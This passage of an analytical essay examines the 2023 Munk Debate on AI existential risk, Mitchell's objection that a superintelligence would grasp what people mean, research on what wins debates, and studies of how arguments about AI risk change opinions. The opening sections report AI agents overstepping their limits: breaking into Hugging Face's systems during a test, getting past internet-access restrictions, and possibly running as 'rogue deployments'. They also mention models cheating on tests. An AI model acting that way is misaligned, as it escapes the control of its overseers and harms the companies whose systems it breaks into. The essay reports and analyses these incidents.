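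Agents have also obtained access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to complete a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sol was one of the models involved. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in is evidence against Mitchell's unstated assumption that a machine can get power only if people give it. METR had reached a similar conclusion earlier that year, after examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

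After the break-in, OpenAI took back some of the autonomy it had given its AI systems. It paused training new models for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly and monitored agents more closely. It also stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it went further and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. It also paused training its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the restrictions on its internet access.

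These are sacrifices for a company in a commercial race, and they count in favour of Mitchell's forecast. They also fit LeCun's expectation that engineers will correct faults as they appear. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, a great improvement on a week. But in each case people restricted the agents only after something had gone wrong, in a test or in the world. Some restrictions were also brief. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August under new safety requirements and released GPT-6 Astra a few days later. Responding after the event works well when the damage is small enough to repair. With a machine able to destroy humanity, people would have to notice the fault and withhold power beforehand, and their record since 2023 gives only modest grounds for confidence that they would.

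### From present systems to a superintelligence

None of these systems is a superintelligence, so no experiment on o3 or Sol can directly refute Mitchell's claim, which is about superintelligence. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even if he is right, general intelligence at roughly the human level falls short of superintelligence.

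The experiments do undermine the general principle Mitchell's argument relies on, that a machine which knows what a request means will carry it out as intended. o3 is the clearest counterexample. Mitchell can still hold that the principle becomes true at some higher level of ability, but she would then need to explain what changes at that level. The models tested so far show no clear movement in that direction.

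This evidence gives the pro side little more support. Tegmark and Bengio were defending a claim about human extinction, and METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, because it was easy to spot and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious, but people discovered and stopped it. Models also do what people ask most of the time, as o3 did in the great majority of its runs on ordinary software tasks.

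## What the debate format rewarded

Bengio and Tegmark left Mitchell's objection largely unanswered, and the debate's rules may partly explain why. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and, after all four had spoken, a three-minute rebuttal. Griffiths then moderated about forty minutes of open discussion before the closing statements. These lengths come from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and Video Highlight. A countdown clock ran during the prepared parts, and Griffiths asked the audience to applaud when it reached zero, which would have made it hard to finish a long explanation.

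The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that increased its share won. Only ticket holders could vote, but many more people could follow the debate later. Munk Debates released it a week afterwards as a 93-minute podcast, *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023). There was also a video, which was locked on one Munk Debates page and free on another, according to *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* on the blog Global Nerdy. The blog linked to a copy on YouTube instead.

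### Was there time for an answer?

Mitchell needed very little time to make the objection. Video Highlight's summary of her six-minute opening statement covers about six topics: the lack of scientific evidence, three extinction scenarios, the harms AI already causes and the danger of unfounded alarm. If she divided her time evenly, she spent about a minute on the scenario in which a machine misreads a request. This is a rough estimate, because the summary doesn't include timings.

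She could be brief because her listeners already knew that a clever assistant understands more than the literal words of a request. A reply had to distinguish understanding a request from acting on it, and instructions from training, and it probably needed an example as well. She spoke for about a minute, and the pro side responded with only a few loosely related remarks, such as the one about Hitler.

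Lack of time is a poor excuse, however. After Mitchell's opening, Tegmark and Bengio together still had about 26 minutes, counting six minutes of rebuttals and perhaps half of the discussion, plus their closing statements. An example such as the salesman paid for each contract would have taken about a minute. They spent their rebuttals on other subjects, such as evidence and the need for regulation.

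The con side also gave its opponents more to answer, because Mitchell and LeCun had different arguments. A listener needed to accept only one to vote against the motion, so Bengio and Tegmark had to rebut both. They could have exposed the disagreement between Mitchell and LeCun by asking Mitchell why LeCun's machine needed guardrails if understanding was enough. The audience voted for a side rather than a speaker, so the disagreement didn't hurt the con side as long as nobody pointed it out.

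The contest may also have discouraged the best reply, which begins by conceding that a superintelligence would understand what people meant. A Toronto group that held an "undebate" on AI six days later complained that debate is "a competition where one side wins and the other loses", according to Now Playing Toronto's *OUR FIRST PUBLIC UNDEBATE* (2023). The group was advertising its own alternative, but speakers in such a competition have a reason to avoid agreeing with their opponents. Still, Mitchell's side won even though she began by conceding that AI carries real risks.

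### A motion with room to move

*Munk Debate on AI*, whose author had some sympathy for LeCun's approach to safety, observes that the debate was not really about the motion, read literally. Tegmark's claim that the risk was not zero and LeCun's that it was negligible can both be true. The two speakers disagreed enormously, but only about the size of the risk. As von Wendt recalled in the comments under his post, LeCun compared AI to the risk from asteroids, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark's own figure for AI was at least ten million times as high.

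Mitchell's objection matters to the size of the risk. Leaving malicious users aside, one can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying three others:

P(catastrophe) = P(people build a superintelligence) × P(it has harmful aims, if they build it) × P(they fail to stop it, if it has such aims)

Multiplying invented values of 50, 20 and 10 percent gives 1 percent. If Mitchell is right that a superintelligence would act on what people mean, the middle value falls almost to zero, and so does the result. To answer her, the pro side had to give a reason for keeping the middle value well above zero, but the speakers often argued about something else.

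Tegmark did not need such a reason if the motion required only a risk above zero. The speaker who made the closing appeal for humility, almost certainly Tegmark, told the audience that even a small chance of disaster should count as an existential threat.

Mitchell could say that superintelligence was not near, and she reminded the audience that similar predictions in the 1950s and 1960s had been wrong. This gave listeners less reason to care how such a machine would behave, whether or not her objection was right.

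The two sides also argued about what should be done. The con side said no demonstrable risk called for a pause or a moratorium. Someone on the pro side replied by comparing AI to medicines, which companies may not sell until they have shown them to be safe. This is a reasonable argument for regulating AI, but a voter could accept it and still think Mitchell was right about superintelligence.

All this happened in one exchange. Griffiths asked why an AI would intend to harm people, which was probably the pro side's best opportunity. The speaker who answered, probably Tegmark, listed the three routes to disaster, then asked LeCun and Mitchell how likely machines were to replace most human tasks within 20 years and how they planned to avoid the three threats. He had changed the subject from a machine's motives to dates and plans, although his side had the most to gain from discussing motives.

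The definition of existential risk that Griffiths read out did not prevent these shifts, because it specified how bad an outcome had to be but not how likely or how soon. *Munk Debate on AI* suggested clearer motions, such as "We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity" or "Researchers should open source frontier AI models." Either would have made the policy question clear, but Mitchell's objection would have been even less central. Someone might want to slow research down because of lost jobs, regardless of what a superintelligence would do. Both sides would have had to discuss her claim if the motion had been that a superintelligence would probably do what people meant.

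### What viewers thought went wrong

Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's design for safe AI, was firmly on the pro side. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years at more than ten percent, though he was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. A few days after the debate, he listed five ways in which the two sides had talked past each other:

1. LeCun counted on people to solve the safety problem and therefore saw no threat, while the pro side wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in a city. They rarely spread, so an outsider may not worry about them, but the fire chief has to think about them constantly.
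2. All four speakers, and Griffiths, drifted into arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. Byrnes pointed out that people would call a giant meteor an existential threat even if it was due to hit Earth in 2123.
3. Both sides made real arguments in ways that also conveyed a mood. He thought this was probably a good way to win a debate and a bad way to find the truth.
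4. They confused the existence of a risk with the policies it might justify. Someone can consider alcoholism a big problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition.
5. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracted people from misinformation and bias. Byrnes objected that this assumed the motion was false instead of showing it.

The misunderstanding objection is not on this list. Byrnes treated it separately, as a real disagreement with Mitchell about whether knowing human norms would lead a machine to follow them. This seems right, because Mitchell's claim was clear enough for the pro side to answer without first clearing up a confusion.

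Von Wendt, who also favored the pro side and called himself heavily biased, blamed the way people judge unfamiliar arguments. Mitchell could appeal to familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology, while Bengio and Tegmark had to explain AI safety ideas that were new to the audience. Von Wendt thought they should have introduced those ideas at the start and returned to them whenever the con side said that an intelligent machine would have no reason to do harm.

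This explains the appeal of Mitchell's remarks about past fears better than that of the misunderstanding objection, which is an argument about what intelligence includes. The pro side used familiar patterns too. Tegmark opened with the growing destructive power of technology, from rocks to bombs and nuclear weapons. Familiar arguments also don't always persuade. One commenter under von Wendt's post thought the con side had made the best points but moved towards Bengio's view, mostly because he already knew and agreed with what the con side said. He is only one viewer, and he said he moved in the opposite direction to the audience.

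Von Wendt also suspected that Mitchell's dismissal of the whole subject had made LeCun look moderate, because LeCun at least admitted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous. Listeners who were unsure might then have settled on what seemed the middle position. He thought the pro side could have tried the same thing by pairing Bengio with someone more alarmed, such as Yudkowsky. He rightly called this explanation "highly speculative", since audience members voted on the motion and were not asked which speaker had moved them.

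Others blamed the pro side for being vague. A commenter under Byrnes's post, who wanted the public to take AI risk seriously, complained that people making the case for it still offered little more than an exponential curve, panic and some hand-waving before the "boom". He wanted a clear scenario that showed each step. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who doubted the threat was real, also found the speakers' arguments speculative and short of crucial details, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Munk Debate on AI (Commentary)*. This complaint carries more weight than a partisan's view of who argued better, because people with opposite sympathies made it.

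But adding detail also has a drawback, as another exchange under Byrnes's post showed. Critics will look for flaws in any particular catastrophe that speakers describe, yet speakers who say only that a clever machine would find a way to cause one seem to be asking for faith. For example, the climate machine was a concrete story, and Mitchell attacked its least plausible detail.

### Research on what wins debates

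In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) analysed 108 American debates from the series Intelligence Squared, held between 2006 and 2015. As in Toronto, two sides argued about a motion, the audience voted before and after, and the side with the larger gain won. Each speaker had seven minutes to open and two minutes to close, with about half an hour of discussion in between. Unlike the Toronto audience, listeners could vote "undecided".

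The researchers followed ideas through a debate by tracking words. A side's "talking points" were the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. In a debate about whether millennials stood a chance, these included "debt" and "boomer" for one side and "economy" and "volunteer" for the other. "Discussion points" were words that a speaker introduced only during the discussion and that the opponents then used at least twice. Each debate had about ten of these.

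Winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Annotators read a sample of 50 of these points to see what speakers did with them. Opponents challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven, and their purpose was unclear in four. The other 13 were not real discussion points, usually because the speakers had used the same word for different ideas.

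The researchers tried to predict the winner of each debate from these patterns, using a model fitted to the other debates. Their best version was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions based on applause and laughter were right 60 percent of the time, and those based on how much each side talked were no better than chance.

The study gives no reason to think that the pro side lost the Toronto debate because it failed to take up Mitchell's objection, one of her main arguments. The clearest result in the study concerns points that first come up in the discussion, but Mitchell introduced her objection in her opening statement, so it would count as a talking point. Winners tended to spend less of the discussion on the talking points of either side (p = 0.05).

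Other moments in Toronto do not clearly favour one side either. Bengio used LeCun's safety proposals as evidence that a problem existed. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of challenge more often among winners, although Bengio made his in his rebuttal. The con side answered the warning that people would hand over control to machines by pointing out that people had adapted to writing and calculators. One viewer sceptical of AI doom thought Tegmark had hardly responded to his opponents, but made a similar complaint about Mitchell. A proper comparison would require a full transcript that identifies the speakers, and even then a single debate could not confirm or refute a tendency with so many exceptions.

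A second study, *Winning on the Merits* by Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, looked at the arguments themselves. It used 118 debates from the same series, including nearly all of those in the first study, so the two do not provide independent evidence. Their model combined the style of the speeches with an estimate of how persuasive each topic was for each side. It picked the winner in 74 percent of debates, compared with 66 percent for a model that used style alone.

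When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for losers. Mitchell's moves from superintelligence to failed predictions and present harms look like this strategy, but nobody has measured whether those topics were stronger for her. Wang and colleagues also found that addressing opponents' arguments, even weak ones, seemed to help speakers. This suggests, more strongly than the first study does, that Tegmark and Bengio should have answered the objection.

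In this research, a "strong" topic is one associated with winning, which is not necessarily a good argument. As a check, three people rated topics without knowing who had won. All three found more strong topics on the winning side, though they often disagreed about particular ones. Both studies also report correlations. A side with a good case may find it easier to answer its opponents, so its answers may not be what wins the votes. A clear reply to Mitchell could plausibly have persuaded some of the Toronto audience, but neither study can show that it would have.

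## What the audience vote shows about persuasiveness

LeCun and Mitchell won because their share of the vote rose, but this does not necessarily show how persuasive their arguments were. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against it. In response to another question from the organisers, 92 percent said they were prepared to change their minds depending on how the debate went. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Griffiths later called that figure extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

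The voting system apparently broke down for the second vote, at the end of the debate, so the organisers asked the audience to vote by email instead. At the end of the video, Von Wendt found a result of 61 percent for the motion and 39 percent against. The organisers later posted final figures of 64 and 36 percent. Von Wendt did not know how many people had answered the email.

He did not explain the difference between the early and final figures either. If the early figure was a partial count, it depended heavily on who had answered by then. For example, if it covered half of the ballots that eventually arrived, the other half must have been 67 percent for the motion, the same share as before the debate.

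### Three points or four

The con side gained three points according to the final figures, and Munk Debates lists the swing as three percent. But Global Nerdy and a commenter under von Wendt's post both reported a gain of four points, and the commenter attributed the difference to rounding.

Rounding could explain the discrepancy between a three-point and a four-point fall. If support for the motion fell from 67.4 to 63.6 percent, the fall would be 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, are three points apart. Those whole numbers are compatible with any fall between two and four points. In an audience of 1,000, a one-point difference is about ten people, which matters far less than who answered the email.

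### The same result with nobody persuaded

Suppose 1,000 people vote before the debate, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and none of them changes their mind. Half of the supporters and 57 percent of the opponents answer the email, which gives 335 votes for the motion and 188 against. The result is 64 percent to 36, and the con side wins by gaining three points. If 65 percent of the opponents had answered, the result would have been the early figure of 61 to 39.

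Opponents of the motion began the evening in a clear minority, and may have been keener to answer because they wanted to reward two speakers who had done well. But supporters may equally have been keener, since many of them thought humanity was in danger. In that case the published figures would understate the swing. If 57 percent of supporters and 50 percent of opponents answered, a real fall in support from 67 to 61 percent would have appeared as a fall to 64.

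The fall from 67 to 64 percent could also be due to chance. A commenter wondered whether it was within the margin of error, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many people answered. As an illustration, suppose a random 500 of the 1,000 answered and nobody had changed their mind. In about 95 percent of such cases, support among those 500 would be within three points of 67 percent, so a fall to 64 is about the largest that chance alone would usually produce. This calculation assumes that both camps were equally likely to answer, so it does not cover the problem of diligence.

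Von Wendt also counted the raised hands of people sitting behind the stage in the video and found them almost evenly split. Griffiths's words suggested to him that the hall had no clear majority either. If the whole audience was about evenly split, the swing to the con side was much larger than the ballots showed. But the people behind the stage were a small part of the audience, and nobody knows how they had voted earlier. People may also vote differently when their neighbours can see their hands.

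### Movement that a net change hides

Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. A commenter under von Wendt's post concluded that people had largely not changed their minds, although 92 percent had been willing to. Both treated the net change in the vote as the share of people who had changed their minds.

Even if all 1,000 people had voted twice, a fall from 670 supporters to 640 would show only that at least 30 people (3 percent) switched sides. As many as 690 (69 percent) could have switched, if 360 supporters moved to the con side and all 330 opponents moved to the pro side.

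Some voters who switched sides may not have been persuaded. Another commenter suggested that the most indecisive voters chose almost at random, which would have helped the con side because the ballot had no "undecided" option. Suppose the debate left 18 percent of each camp so unsure that they tossed a coin. For every 1,000 voters, about 120 supporters of the motion would toss a coin and 60 of them would switch, while about 60 opponents would toss one and 30 would switch. The pro side would lose 30 votes overall and finish on 64 percent. Random voting moves any majority towards an even split, so a debate that only confuses people tends to favour the side that starts behind.

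People can also change their minds without changing their vote. Someone who arrived thinking the risk of extinction was 40 percent and left thinking it was 10 might vote for the motion both times, since the motion doesn't specify a probability. The result would then not reflect the change, even if Mitchell's objection caused it.

### From the vote to one argument

Even if the con side did win over 180 people, the audience voted only on the motion, so the result cannot show what persuaded them. It might have been Mitchell's point about understanding, LeCun's confidence in engineers, the failed predictions of the 1960s, or simply dislike of the way Tegmark argued. The misunderstanding objection could have won over a hundred people while something else Mitchell said drove a hundred away, leaving the same net change as if she had made neither point. The vote also cannot show whether her objection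 persuaded people because it was strong or because the replies were weak.

The audience members had also bought tickets to hear four researchers debate AI in Toronto, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. They had heard about it during a spring of open letters and alarming headlines, and many may have already known the speakers' views. The same argument might be more or less convincing to people who would never buy such a ticket.

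Opinion polls do not fix this, because the answers depend on the question and on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a national poll from July 2023 in which 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent agreed with the same statement. The 70 percent is not directly comparable to Toronto's 67 percent, because someone who puts the risk at one percent could call reducing it a global priority and still vote against the motion.

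### What listeners made of the objection

Gans attended the debate and wrote down his recollections the next day. He recalled the objection as one of Mitchell's two main points, along with her view that superintelligent machines would not arrive soon. His version of the objection was looser than hers because it left out the step about understanding what people want.

He already opposed the motion, and he found all four speakers too superficial to persuade him. By his account, none of them stated his three main reasons for opposing it. One was that nobody has seen any alien superintelligences, although they would have had billions of years to spread through space.

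Gans's reaction also shows how little a vote can reveal. LeCun made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to work out the problems, so one of the con side's main arguments backfired with him. But his worry was about shorter-term dangers and did not change his view of the motion, so if he voted twice, he would have counted as a con voter both times.

Other listeners' recollections of the objection match their own opinions. One viewer who was sceptical of AI doom counted it among Mitchell's good arguments. Von Wendt also remembered it, but rejected it. These few accounts suggest that the objection was memorable, but none of these people reports changing sides because of it.

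### Experiments with arguments for AI risk

Researchers can learn more by asking people for their views before and after showing them an argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a "small and scrappy" poll that did this. The group surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. It asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. Ten of the arguments were for the risk, and the other was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

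In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percent for the real arguments. About 175 people changed their estimates, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, with only 25 more people raising their estimates than lowering them. Some of the changes were probably noise. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

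The first round is more relevant to the Toronto debate because AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In later rounds, AI Impacts removed the counterarguments and estimates rose overall. The first round was tiny and AI Impacts did not check its data carefully, but the difference suggests that a few short sceptical points can outweigh the argument they answer.

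The counterarguments may have affected people in that round even if they didn't find them good. A reader of the post proposed printing a reply under each counterargument, hoping to cancel the effect of the "mere existence of a counterargument" and leave only the effect of the argument itself. If there is such an effect, Mitchell's objection could have moved some voters simply by showing them that an expert had an answer, whether or not they thought it through. A prompt reply from Tegmark or Bengio might then have helped their side simply by showing that the objection had an answer too.

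The poll also gives a reason to distrust people's own accounts of what persuaded them. Respondents rated the argument about music third most compelling, but it was third worst at raising their estimates. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Even if Munk Debates had asked the audience which argument they found most compelling, the answers might not have shown which one changed their votes.

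AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* does not include the misunderstanding objection among its arguments or counterarguments. The argument closest to the climate machine is that people will build highly competent AI agents but will not work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. One counterargument is that AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans, but that counterargument does not appeal to the machine's understanding of what people want.

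The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. They included powerful people choosing futures that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous tools, and events moving too fast for people to control. Arguments about bad new agents did less well. If the Toronto audience was similar, Mitchell's objection was not aimed at the pro side's most persuasive route to disaster, and even a complete refutation might have changed few votes. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, so having a Turing Award winner may not have helped the pro side much, especially since the other side had one too.

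Experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: one by Stuart Russell about alignment, an older one by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

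Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field could not show that any of them had a significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, so the survey could easily have missed a modest change. About 90 percent of the invited researchers did not take part.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Some 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That would support von Wendt's view that the pro side should have explained its basic ideas at the start. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. People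 who are already worried may also read more about the subject. If ignorance were the main cause, a text by Russell might have made a clearer difference, though a short excerpt can't teach much.

None of Field's nine statements expresses the misunderstanding objection. Field drew them from the most common objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers, so few of those researchers may have raised it. The closest statement is that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 37 percent agreed with it. Someone could reject that statement and still think a superintelligence would pursue its goals in the way people intended.

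The study by Kestin and Soares comes closest to the situation in Toronto and shows a better way to count. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered a survey before the event and 113 answered one afterwards. Kestin and Soares matched 89 people across both surveys and used only those people's answers in their main comparison.

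Of those 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range of probability, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not move. The median estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to 70 percent. Unlike in Toronto, unequal returns could not create this shift, because the same people answered both times. The shift could still be unrepresentative of the audience if people annoyed by the talk left without filling in the second survey. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the survey's two authors had just spent an hour making the case for alarm. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates.

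One of Kestin's questions resembled Mitchell's objection. He asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data, which could make them better at interpreting human goals and values. The ten people who described themselves as experts were the only group in which nobody moved up, and two of them moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that this question may have resonated more with experts. But a shift of two people could easily be chance, and nobody asked those two why they had changed their answers. Everyone at the event also heard Soares's talk, so there was no comparison group to isolate the effect of Kestin's question.

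So none of these studies tests the misunderstanding objection. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group would hear the story of the climate machine, the second would hear the story and Mitchell's objection, and the third would hear both, plus the reply that a machine might understand people without caring about them. The researchers would then ask how likely a superintelligence was to have harmful aims, because the objection bears more directly on that than on the motion. They could also ask the Toronto question, but that would require a much larger audience than a concert hall can hold. They would need about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 67 and 64 percent, at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.
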